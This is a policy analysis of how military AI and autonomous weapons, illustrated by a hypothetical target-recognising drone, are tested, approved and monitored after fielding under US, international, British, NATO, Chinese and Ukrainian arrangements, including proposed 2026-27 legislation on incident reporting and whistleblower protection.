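The department's 2022 plan for putting Responsible AI into practice set out 64 lines of effort, and department records listed 29 of them as unfinished in April 2026. The unfinished items may differ greatly in importance. The council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because its members had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told the auditors that they had run into problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The council has since met again, but it still has no charter that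 says how often it must meet. GAO recommended that the department write a charter and address the division's staffing needs, and the department agreed to both.

Even where guidance exists, it may not reach the people who need it. For *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), Daniel Lugo and James Davis of Purdue University took two hypothetical programmes, one for an AI system and one for conventional software, through the planning phase of the software acquisition pathway. They recorded whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support at each point where officials would have to write a document or make a decision.

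The rules covered cybersecurity and modular software development well. They gave weak guidance, or none, on how to manage training data, how to trace a model's behaviour back to its data and design, when to retrain it and what to do when its performance drifts. Supplementary documents covered some of what was missing. Lugo and Davis list twenty documents that a programme office may have to consult, and the five written specifically about AI are all supplements. The core instruction on testing dates from 2020.

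The drone's programme office must therefore write a test strategy without a rule on how far recognition may fall before the army retrains the network. One office might set the limit at two percentage points and another at ten. Lugo and Davis recommend creating an AI branch of the pathway and adding the missing questions to documents that programmes already have to produce.

The study analyzes rules closely but does not include observations of officials at work. An experienced manager might fill gaps in the rules without help, and a bad one might ignore even clear instructions. The study also stops before the execution phase, when models drift. Its list of twenty documents omits Directive 3000.09, which would add a duty to monitor for changes if the AI system were a weapon.

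### What companies keep to themselves

Testers still face the proprietary claims that Porter and colleagues described in 2020. According to Bot Mutiny, the Air Force reported in the 2025 survey that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

CNAS warns of "hidden AI", meaning AI components that users and testers do not know about, so testers may not think to ask about them. Suppose the company describes the drone's tracking unit as signal processing, although it contains a small neural network. The testers would treat it as conventional code and, after an update, might rerun far fewer tests than a retrained network needs. CNAS recommends contracts that require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI and how engineers built them.

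Companies may want to keep a design secret because it may be most of what a start-up owns, and a government that can read it may hand it to a competitor. The two sides can agree on a price for disclosure before they sign. But the department is in a weak position to negotiate because it does not systematically learn from its own contracts. Officials there and at three other agencies told GAO that they were not prepared to collect lessons from AI purchases because agency policy did not require it. Those lessons would have included which terms on data rights and testing worked.

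Congress has considered imposing data-rights and reporting requirements on contractors. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate drafts of the annual defence law. Both would by default give the government "government purpose rights", which broadly let it use and share technical data for its own work but not commercially. The House draft would apply these rights to technical data and software under almost any contract. The Senate draft would apply them only to noncommercial products, so a company that sold its drone as a commercial product would not be covered. A separate bipartisan bill of October 2026 would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

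### Rewards for fielding quickly

A manager who fields a drone on time gets credit immediately. A rare fault in the drone may only appear in a war, which may come three years later, under a different manager, or never. Good testing gets little praise because nobody hears about the accidents it prevents.

Recent orders have strengthened this bias. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements, as part of an effort to field urgently needed equipment faster. GAO reports that his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, issued in January 2026, put the department on a wartime footing, set new timelines for developing AI and called for an "AI first" force. The strategy also tied Responsible AI to models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. That requirement concerns what a supplier may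 forbid its customer to do, so a model that mistakes buses for lorries could still meet it.

Funding rules may have the same effect. Field notes a House proposal to let the executives in charge of weapon portfolios move up to 10% of their research, development and testing budgets into buying equipment. That could save good prototypes that stall for lack of production money, but it would also let executives take money from testing to pay for purchases.

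There is less evidence that officials avoid tests because of these rewards. Staff of the operational test office told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational tests and some live-fire tests, which measure how well a weapon destroys targets and survives attack. GAO did not treat this possibility as an established practice.

### The case for speed

The department's case starts from a real failure to deliver quickly. In June 2025, its major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years in 2019. A drone that took 12 years to deliver would face jammers designed a decade after its requirements were set. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the "lagging pace" at which the armed forces buy new technology and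 their slow use of lessons from modern battlefields.

Hegseth said the cuts were meant to remove work that was redundant or not required by law, and some of the office's work probably did duplicate that of the services' own test agencies. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's processes.

War may also be a better test of some things than a range. No range has the enemy's newest jammer, and Anduril's Ghost drones apparently improved because the first ones had struggled in Ukraine. Uncrewed aircraft can also crash on a range without killing a pilot. CNAS argues that the department's test safety rules should reflect this, which would make tests of uncrewed systems more efficient.

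All of this is reason to test faster, but much of it is not reason to test less. Programmes often blame delays on problems that tests uncover, but GAO says testing is often only the "canary in the coal mine". Managers promise too much at the start, and this becomes clear only in late tests, when repairs are expensive. Removing the test would leave the problem in the weapon. The companies that GAO recommends as examples are fast because they test constantly from the beginning, which requires more testers in the early years of a programme. An office that has just lost half its civilian posts will struggle to provide them.

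The lower risk to test crews is also a reason to test harder, because testers can fly a drone with nobody aboard into bad weather, jam its radio and keep going until it fails. Removing the pilot does not protect soldiers and civilians on the ground from a mistaken attack.

Armed forces can learn in combat only from failures that somebody notices. When a scouting drone loses its radio link, its operator notices and will report the problem the same day, but a drone that attacks the wrong lorry 40 kilometres behind the front may be recorded as a success. To find and fix such an error, the army would need software logs, people to read them and a quick way to test the repair, and it is already short of all three.

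But delaying a weapon can also lead to deaths. Suppose the drone would save one soldier every ten days. If the army tested it for 60 more days, six soldiers would die whom the drone would have saved. If the extra tests have a 30% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill twenty people before anyone corrected it, they also save six lives on average, and the choice is even. At 10% the army should field the drone, and at 60% it should keep testing. This calculation gives soldiers and bystanders equal weight, which many people would reject, and it leaves out the law of war. But it shows what the two sides would have to estimate to settle the argument for a given weapon. Commanders can estimate how many lives the weapon would save, but it takes experienced testers to estimate how many lives more testing would save.

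### What Congress did about testing and approval

In June 2026 the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed to write most of Directive 3000.09 into law, with changes, in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The bill would keep the directive's two reviews, one before prototyping or formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering would carry out both and consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on the second.

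This change would correct one weakness of the directive, under which neither of the officials who oversee testing signs off on a weapon before it is fielded. But it would create another by replacing three officials who have different interests with a single under secretary who may want the weapon to succeed. That under secretary is also responsible for developing new technology, and has been in charge of the chief digital and AI officer since August 2025.

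Under the bill, an approval would last three years. The department would then have to review the weapon again, even if it had exempted the weapon under the old rules. A "substantially similar variant" of an approved system would count as approved. This would spare the army a full review when it repaints a system, but officials could stretch the term to cover a system with a retrained network.

The boldest provision would require the director of the operational test office to ensure that every covered system works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy, whatever its acquisition pathway and whether or not it is on the office's oversight list. This would give the cheap army drone the outside check it now lacks. But the duty would cover AI capabilities as well as weapons, and the office had 45 authorised civilian posts in January. The administration had also asked Congress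 to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Without more staff, the director could meet the duty only by relying on the services' own tests.

The bill's exceptions would leave other gaps. Like the directive, the bill exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks, which could include systems such as Patriot. The directive still requires tests for these weapons. The bill limits the director's new duty to systems covered by its general policy, so the duty would not cover exempt weapons, although other testing rules would still apply. A weapon without continuous human monitoring could also be exempted if the defense secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. During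 a conflict, the under secretary could temporarily waive the updated legal review.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence law includes language that largely follows the Coons-Reed text, as well as a register of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association reports that the Republican majority accepted the language in a draft that also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The House passed its own draft by 216 votes to 212 in July. According to the watchdog group POGO (2026), a motion to bring the committee's draft to the Senate floor failed, 50 to 46, so the full Senate did not debate it before negotiations with the House.

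The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* on 8 December, but it still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. The text has a section on the operational test office's deputy directors, whose posts the 2025 reorganisation had abolished, and on the availability of the office's annual reports. Other sections cover regional test hubs, an alternative test pathway for designated programmes, test corridors for small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed vessels. It also provides for a "test and evaluation repository". In the version Field described in July, this was a register of test facilities, which would help a programme find a range but not give it another programme's data.

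None of the headings in the act's title on research and testing mentions the Coons-Reed reviews. The negotiators may still have kept them elsewhere in the act, because the Senate draft placed many of its AI provisions in a later title.

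## What do other countries and international rules require?

Few countries have published anything as detailed as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, but most have a legal duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including the United Kingdom, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States and Türkiye have not, although American policy requires a legal review anyway.

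### What Article 36 requires

A state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". If such a state buys the lorry-hunting drone, its lawyers check whether any treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, whether its users can direct it at military targets rather than civilians, and whether they can limit its effects. The warhead's design largely determines whether the suffering would be unnecessary. For the other questions, the lawyers need test results showing how often the drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target, and in what conditions.

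If tests show that the drone makes few mistakes in open desert but many in towns, the lawyers can approve it for the desert only. But Article 36 sets no minimum amount of testing, and it does not require states to publish their reviews or let anyone else check them. A state could approve a weapon on very little evidence, and other states would probably never find out.

### When the software changes after the review

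A single review works well for a shell, because next year's shells will behave like this year's, but the drone's software may change every week. Suppose the lawyers approved a version that recognises 95% of target lorries and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for targets. Engineers then retrain the network, and the figures become 97% and 3%. On a road with 200 civilian vehicles for every target, the old version wrongly selects about two civilian vehicles for each target it finds, and the new one about six. The new version recognises more targets, but it is much more dangerous to civilians than the one the lawyers approved.

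States could repeat the weapon review after every change that matters. The Red Cross has long favoured this, and its 2006 guide to weapon reviews covers modifications to weapons that have already passed one. But deciding which changes to a neural network matter requires testing, so a state might have to do much of the testing for a new review just to find out whether it needs one.

Small changes also add up. If each of twenty weekly updates raised the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, the rate would rise from 1% to 3%, and each update might look too small to send to the lawyers. Engineers could catch this by comparing every update with the version the lawyers approved rather than the previous week's.

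It is hard to say what lawyers should review when weapons are networked. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), considers a network of sensors, software and weapons in which a different part may identify the target each time. The combination that counts as the weapon "cannot necessarily be determined in advance", so testers and lawyers cannot examine every version of it beforehand. Sari adds that equipment that is not a weapon might need an Article 36 review because it can feed data into an attack.

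### Where the UN talks stood at the end of 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts drafted "elements" that a future agreement might contain, and adopted them on 4 September 2026.

The elements cover systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without an operator's intervention. According to an automatically generated United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that a system's capability matters, not the purpose of its design. American policy relies instead on the owner's intention, so a drone that the United States classes as semi-autonomous might still fit the UN description.

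The testing provisions in the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) were recommendations. States "should" test these weapons, including with realistic simulations of their use, and review any modification that significantly affects the weapon's targeting functions or expected effects. Even the legal review of new weapons was only recommended. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that a few participants wanted reviews, testing and training to be obligatory. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that Article 36 already makes reviews obligatory for the states it binds.

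The later wording is stronger on legal reviews and weaker on people's understanding of a weapon. Shortly before the group adopted the text, Türkiye listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that now say "must". But it said the word reflects only the obligations each state already has, so Türkiye, which is outside the protocol, would take on no new ones. It also said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. In United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another transcript, the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text now aims to ensure only that people can understand the weapon. A state might satisfy that wording by giving operators an accurate manual, even if they never read it.

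The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that states should keep the July draft's passages on testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and on making targeting functions adequately predictable and reliable. The paper did not propose a fixed interval for repeating legal reviews or define which updates should trigger a new one.

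The paper also called on states to restore a limit they had dropped, under which autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This limit would make testing easier, because a network can learn what a tank looks like. But a bus that carried soldiers in the morning looks the same when it carries commuters in the afternoon, so more training pictures would not help the network tell the two uses apart.

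The December draft was firmer on learning from failures, but narrow. States "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the law of war, and to take appropriate action. A drone attack on a bus could qualify. The Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns probably would not, because the law of war does not generally prohibit hitting one's own side by mistake. A near miss with no suspected violation would not qualify either. Because the mechanisms are internal, a state that found a dangerous fault would have no duty under this rule to tell another state that had bought the same drone. In September the chair shortened a paragraph near the end of the text to its essentials so that it would not interfere in "internal matters". That paragraph may have been the rule on incidents, which came last in the December draft, so the final version may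 require even less.

None of this is binding yet. The group wrote the elements without deciding whether they would become a treaty, and recommended that the convention's review conference endorse them in November. Over 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions, but still wanted to negotiate from what remained. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

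On 21 November the conference agreed to open a path towards an international agreement, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). It did not agree to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. States therefore ended the year with no new international duty to test these weapons.

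### What Britain requires of its own staff

The UK's main policy is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It covers weapons and many other uses of AI, such as software that recognises objects in surveillance pictures and language models in personnel departments. It applies to all ministry staff, including trials units, from the first research on a system to its disposal. It is an internal policy and not a law, but staff have to comply where it says "must". It uses "should" for recommended practice.

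One of its firmest testing rules covers civilian machines that the forces buy for military use. Staff must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the designers had in mind and those of military use, and then test the AI to find where its performance drops. If the army bought a drone built to inspect power lines in good weather, it would have to test how the drone performs in smoke, under jamming and against an enemy trying to fool the camera.

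JSP 936 gives no scale for how dependable a system has to be. It requires that confidence in the system match how much people rely on it, and the "risk owner", the official who answers for the risk, must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence is adequate. The risk owner should therefore judge the evidence again when a network is retrained. But a risk owner who wants the system in service may be lenient, and the Responsible AI Senior Officer, who helps oversee the work, belongs to the same organisation.

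The policy also lets staff tailor the requirements for systems that cannot comply, if they assess and manage the extra risk. The ministry calls the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. An outsider therefore cannot infer from the policy how the forces test any particular drone. A risk-assessment toolkit that accompanies the policy is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, one of a set of discussion aids that researchers made with the government's defence laboratory. Another of these aids, *Principles into Practice*, advises project teams to monitor systems regularly, report malfunctions and act on the reports, but this advice is not part of the directive.

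*AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, examines the requirements. According to a summary by Pulse Augur, a news aggregator, the paper shows practical difficulties in applying the policy and a need for better assurance methods.

### NATO and China

NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to six principles. One of these, reliability, includes testing AI within well-defined uses and throughout its life cycle. In 2023 the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard meant to help governments and companies check AI projects against the principles. NATO's revised 2024 strategy called for an alliance-wide testing "landscape" that would draw on a network of test centres. Shared centres could save small countries from building their own ranges and simulators.

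But these are political commitments, and each member still decides what its own forces use. If a Norwegian test centre approved the drone after testing it in snow, the Spanish army would still need evidence from dry hills in summer. It could reuse the Norwegian evidence about the radio link and the abort order if Norway and the company agreed to share it.

Much less is public about China. As a party to Additional Protocol I, it has the same duty as Britain to review new weapons. Chinese regulations on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022. State media described a sequence of performance tests, operational tests and in-service assessment, which resembles the American one on paper. Their description does not show how Chinese testers deal with neural networks, whether they can stop a weapon that a senior commander wants, or what they do after a failure.

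China has said more about which weapons it would ban. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it called weapons unacceptable if they combine several features, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they can learn to do more than humans expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. The ban would not cover the lorry-hunting drone as long as its operator could call it off, no matter how badly it distinguished lorries from buses. In September 2026 China welcomed the experts' report and called for a new mandate that all sides could accept.

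### Ukraine's short route from the front to the factory

Ukrainian units often tell manufacturers directly what went wrong, through messaging groups, phone calls and visits from engineers. Brave1, a government body founded in 2023, connects the armed forces with companies. Since 2025 units have also been able to earn points by uploading video of confirmed strikes and use them to order drones through Brave1's online market. A company whose drones keep missing can therefore lose orders quickly.

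Manufacturers often describe changing software or radio frequencies within days or weeks. Most of these accounts come from companies and officials with a reason to stress their speed, and they tend to describe successes. Anduril's account of its improved Ghost drone, for example, gives no figures for how much better the new model coped with jamming.

Ukraine has also simplified the checks that a new drone must pass before its forces can buy it. When a change reaches the front in a week, there is little time for separate developmental and operational tests, or for regression testing (repeating old tests to see whether the change broke anything).

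The effect of skipping these steps depends on the kind of fault. Suppose jamming brings down half of a unit's drones. The company sends new radio software, and the next twenty flights all succeed. If the software had made no difference, the chance of that would be 0.5^20, or about one in a million, so the unit has good reason to believe the repair worked. But suppose the same update also makes the drone attack the wrong vehicle on one flight in fifty. The chance of seeing no such mistake in twenty flights is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the unit would probably report a complete success.

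The points scheme does little to correct this, because crews earn points for confirmed hits and have no similar reason to upload mistakes. For a country under attack, fixing common faults quickly may still be worth the risk of missing rare ones. Ukraine also has the Article 36 duty, but little is public about whether its lawyers review a drone again after its targeting software changes.

### How the arrangements compare

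Nothing public in these arrangements clearly requires one state to warn another about a fault in a weapon they both use. The table's entries for the UN elements follow the December 2025 draft.

| Arrangement | Who must test | Who judges the evidence | What reopens approval | Who learns the results | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | The article names no tester | The state that wants the weapon | The article sets no trigger; the Red Cross guide includes modifications | Whoever the state chooses | Yes, for states that have joined the protocol |
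| UN elements | States | The same states | Changes with a significant impact on targeting or effects | Other states, if a state volunteers its practices | No |
| JSP 936 | Ministry teams | Risk owners inside the ministry | Risk owners reassess the evidence throughout the system's life | Mainly officials responsible for the risk | Yes, for ministry staff, where it says "must" |
| NATO principles | Members and NATO bodies | Each member, for its own forces | No common trigger, though testing should continue for life | Allies, by agreement | Politically, not legally |
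| Chinese regulations | Military testers | Military authorities | Assessment continues in service, but the triggers are not public | Not public | Yes, inside the armed forces |
| Ukrainian practice | Companies and the defence ministry, with more learned in combat | The ministry at first, then the units that order drones | A complaint can bring a new version without a new approval | The units and the manufacturer | Entry checks do; direct feedback is largely informal |

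## How can someone raise a concern about a system that passed?

Suppose the lorry-hunting drone passes its tests and the army fields it. It labels a bus as a target lorry and turns to attack. Trees hide the bus, and the drone breaks off, as it should when it loses sight of a target. The incident causes no injury or damage and breaks no rule. The operator who replays the video may be the only person who knows that the drone can mistake that kind of bus for a lorry.

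### Who finds out first

Other people may discover the same fault in other ways. A maintainer who services twenty drones might notice that only those with a new camera lens make the mistake. A tester might find it in the next version and realise that the fielded version has it too. An engineer at the company knows which pictures the network was trained on and may see logs from several customers. An ally that bought the drone might fly it over crowded roads before the Americans do. If the drone mistakes a bus for a lorry and destroys it, the people who investigate harm to civilians may be the first to learn, weeks later, that it was carrying passengers.

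Automatic monitoring could catch some of these mistakes without anyone's help. But GAO's survey of ten Pentagon uses of AI found that some officials do not know whether anyone will monitor their systems. The surveyed projects included weapons for counter-camouflage and target recognition, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). If nobody monitors a system, the army depends on people to report what they see.

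### Channels built for other problems

The American armed forces have several reporting channels, which mostly deal with broken parts, accidents or misconduct.

A maintainer who finds a cracked rotor files a product quality deficiency report. The standard form asks for the part's stock number, serial number, contract, hours of use and current location, so that engineers can examine it and trace others from the same batch. These reports can also cover faulty design, so the drone's operator could file one about the fault involving the bus. But she has no broken part to send. If engineers test the drone's software on a bench with ordinary pictures of buses, it will probably pass, and they may close the report because they can't reproduce the fault.

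A mishap report requires injury or damage. Under the department's 2019 thresholds, a death or $2.5 million of damage puts an accident in the most serious class. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use those statements to punish them, so crews have a reason to be frank about their own errors. The bus incident caused no injury or damage, so it is not a mishap. A hazard or near-miss report would suit it better, because those reports cover events that could have caused harm. But the operator still has to recognise the hazard, and a safety office used to dealing with icy runways and tired crews may not know which software logs to request.

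Test reports carefully describe the conditions of each failure, and the operational test office can take bad results to Congress. But testers score what is in their test plan. If the drone had chased the bus during a trial of its radio link, they might have recorded the trial as a success because the link worked.

The chain of command is the fastest way to raise a concern. A commander can ground the drones the same night or forbid them to choose their own targets. But a commander who judges the mission by its result may see no problem to report, and each higher level receives a shorter account. Commanders may also fail to act on a known fault, as they did on the Gettysburg.

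Inspectors general stand outside that chain and can demand documents. They handle fraud, broken rules and reprisals well. A wrong label on a bus is none of these, so an inspector general would probably refer the technical question to the programme office that bought the drone. An inspector general becomes more useful if that office then hides or ignores the report. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an overhaul of the inspector general process in September 2025 and promised "no more anonymous complaints", which may deter people who would only report anonymously.

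An allied operator would normally report to their own forces, which could contact the American programme office or the company. A survivor or an aid worker can report an attack on a bus but cannot know which drone was involved or which version of its software it was running.

### What the law protects

Federal law protects many of the people who report concerns, but the protection depends on their job, whom they tell and what they report. Section 1034 of Title 10, the military whistleblower law, forbids reprisals against service members for lawful communications with an inspector general or a member of Congress, whatever the subject. If a service member tells her commander instead, the law protects her only if she reasonably believes her information shows certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include a breach of law or regulation, gross mismanagement and "a substantial and specific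 danger to public health or safety".

Section 4701 gives employees of contractors and subcontractors similar protection. They can take their evidence to Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the officials who oversee the contract, or the people at their own company who investigate misconduct. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most of the department's civilian staff. None of these laws protects someone who gives classified details to a journalist.

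An engineer whose data show that the drone mistakes one bus in fifty for a lorry could reasonably call that a substantial and specific danger. An operator who has watched a drone ignore one lorry for no obvious reason would have a weaker case. Her report might be just as valuable if ten other operators had seen the same thing, but she has no way of knowing whether they have.

For contractors' employees and civilian staff, the legal test for reprisal is fairly generous to the person who reports. Suppose the engineer reports her data and her manager then takes her off the project, citing both the report and two missed deadlines. She has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have moved her anyway. But she can seek a remedy only after the reprisal, and she may be off the project for a long time while investigators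 examine the case.

### Why people stay silent

Some reprisals are too small to prove. An operator who annoys her commander by raising a concern may get worse shifts or a lukewarm appraisal, and nobody will record the reason.

Secrecy also makes reporting risky, because a person who uses the wrong channel may break the law or a contract. The operator may not know whether the drone's video is too highly classified to send to a maintainer in another unit. The company's engineer may know that the training pictures included few buses, but the company may regard that as a trade secret. Firms also have their own reasons to say little. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, warns that broad reporting of vulnerabilities could make contractors more hesitant to share unfinished models with the government. Wiley advises contractors, so it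 has an interest in lighter reporting duties, but companies may well react this way.

Many people will doubt that they saw a fault. When a drone ignores a lorry, it may have failed to recognise it, or it may have correctly identified a decoy. In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group ARI argues that armed forces cannot rely on operators to spot a neural network's confident mistakes as they happen. ARI is arguing for a policy, since it wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before most autonomous lethal attacks, and it gives no measured rate at which operators miss errors. Still, if operators miss many of them, a reporting system would also need people to review recordings later.

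People also stop reporting problems when their reports bring no repair or reply. The Army left the Patriot's identification equipment unrepaired even though it had failed in exercises, and nobody has said publicly whether the four sailors' written warning about the Navy's stopped boats led to a repair.

### What civil aviation learned

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low their approach clearance allowed them to fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

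The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Many pilots distrusted it because the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what happened. An analyst may telephone for details, and NASA then removes the names and returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, who can keep it as proof. The FAA may not use the report for enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Even if the FAA learns of a violation from somebody else, it waives the penalty as long as:

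- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it;
- the FAA has not found the same person in violation during the previous five years.

The FAA can still record the violation, but a pilot who reports an honest mistake knows fairly precisely what protection the report will give.

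Collecting reports centrally makes a rare fault easier to recognize. Suppose thirty units each fly the drone fifty times a month, and it mislabels a bus on one flight in 500. The army would average three cases a month, but each unit would see one only about every ten months and might dismiss it as a fluke. Even if crews reported only a fifth of the cases to a central office, the office would receive a second report after a little over three months on average.

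The office could not work out how often the fault occurs from the number of reports. If it persuaded every crew to report, the count would rise from 0.6 a month to 3, even though the drone had not become any worse. NASA warns users of its own data about this problem, because people choose whether to report and some kinds of event attract more reports than others. Genuine reports establish only a minimum number of events. A commander who ranked units by their number of reports would penalise the most honest crews.

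Armed forces would find it harder than NASA to hide who made a report. Thousands of airline pilots might have flown a particular approach, but perhaps only one crew was flying a particular version of a drone over a particular road at dusk. Removing the time, place and software version would protect the crew but make the report useless. A receiving office could instead keep the name in a separate file and give investigators the technical details, which would at least stop the name from circulating. The office should not command the crew or manage the purchase of the drone, for the same reason that pilots preferred reporting to NASA rather than the FAA. The Air Force already runs an identity-protected reporting programme for aircrews, so this kind of confidentiality is possible in the military.

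### The AI incident programme proposed for 2027

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a central reporting programme for all of the department's AI, from development to use in the field. The text appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft of the annual defence law. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

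- causes unintended harm to operations, safety or security;
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- materially worsens mission performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions;
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

An AI vulnerability is an exploitable weakness or a systemic issue that could materially affect the mission, compromise the system, endanger safety or lead to unintended behaviour.

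The drone's pursuit of the bus would count as an incident under the last part of the definition, because without the trees it might have killed the passengers. A tendency to mistake buses for lorries would also count as a vulnerability. The definition is therefore an improvement on channels that accept reports only after damage. The drone that ignored one lorry is a harder case, since the crew would have to decide whether this "materially" worsened its performance, which they could not know from one flight. A sensible receiving office would accept doubtful reports and make that judgement itself.

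Under the draft, the defense secretary would appoint an official to collect reports, look for trends and issue alerts. The programme would need a way to obtain logs, system data and information about the model promptly. The official would sort each report by whether it needed a response locally, from the programme that owns the system, or across the department. Only department-wide cases would require a written corrective action plan and a check that its measures were in place before operational use of the system continued. A mistake seen by one crew could easily be classed as local, even though every drone in the army runs the same software.

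The draft requires "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline, and Wiley's lawyers found it unclear who would have to report. It also does not require the official to reply to the person who reported, so an operator could again hear nothing back.

Its protection for reporters is weaker than it looks. Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could make protected disclosures in good faith, and the department could not retaliate against them "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley's lawyers warned contractors that this may protect them less than they hope.

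In the case of the manager who cited both a report and two missed deadlines, the test under existing law is whether the report contributed to the decision. Under the draft, the department could argue that it had not acted on the report alone. The word "alone" may serve the reasonable purpose of stopping people from escaping punishment for their own misconduct by reporting it. The FAA's rules achieve that more precisely by listing what they exclude. A better clause would forbid any reprisal that the report contributed to and let the department act on misconduct it could prove independently of the report.

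The clause also restrains only the department. If the drone's manufacturer dismissed an engineer for reporting, she would still have to rely on the existing contractor law. The manufacturer itself would gain a protection that the existing law does not provide, because the draft would forbid the department to punish a company with an adverse contract decision based on the company's report alone.

The House committee approved its bill in June with the programme among its technology provisions, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. All the Republicans and several Democrats voted for it, and 12 Democrats voted against. The full House passed its version on 22 July, and negotiators then merged it with the version the Senate Armed Services Committee reported on 16 June.

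It is not yet clear whether the programme survived those negotiations. The contents list of the text that the U.S. House of Representatives printed on 8 December shows no such programme in the title on research and testing. But the House had placed it in Title XV, on cyberspace, so the negotiators may still have kept it. The department should not tell operators that they have the new protection until it has checked that the final Title XV includes the programme.

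### Kelly's bill and a repository without a public opening

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require the department to give operators of autonomous weapons and military AI a way to report doubts about a weapon's reliability, or about the controls and displays, "without fear of reprisal". An operator could then report a confusing screen before it contributed to an accident. The aim is broader than the House draft's, but the bill does not define reprisal, specify who would investigate it or give victims a remedy. The reporting provision also mentions only operators, leaving out maintainers, testers and company engineers.

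A separate part of Kelly's bill would create a central repository modelled, as far as practicable, on aviation safety reporting. It would require reports of malfunctions that affect the use of force, unintended or anomalous behaviour, and failures between people and machines that weaken human control. It would also require a report whenever a system selects a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, whether or not it goes on to attack. The bus incident fits that last description. "Anomalous" behaviour might even cover the drone that ignored a lorry, without anyone having to show that harm was likely.

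The repository would send findings to the rest of the department and brief congressional committees twice a year. Those briefings would be classified. The House programme would instead give the committees an unclassified annual report covering the number of reports, any trends and the corrective action taken. An unclassified report would let outsiders ask questions, although its totals could not serve as failure rates.

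Senator Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the Senate committee's defence bill, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. It is unclear whether the committee's register of failures and near misses survived the negotiations, or what happened to the House programme.

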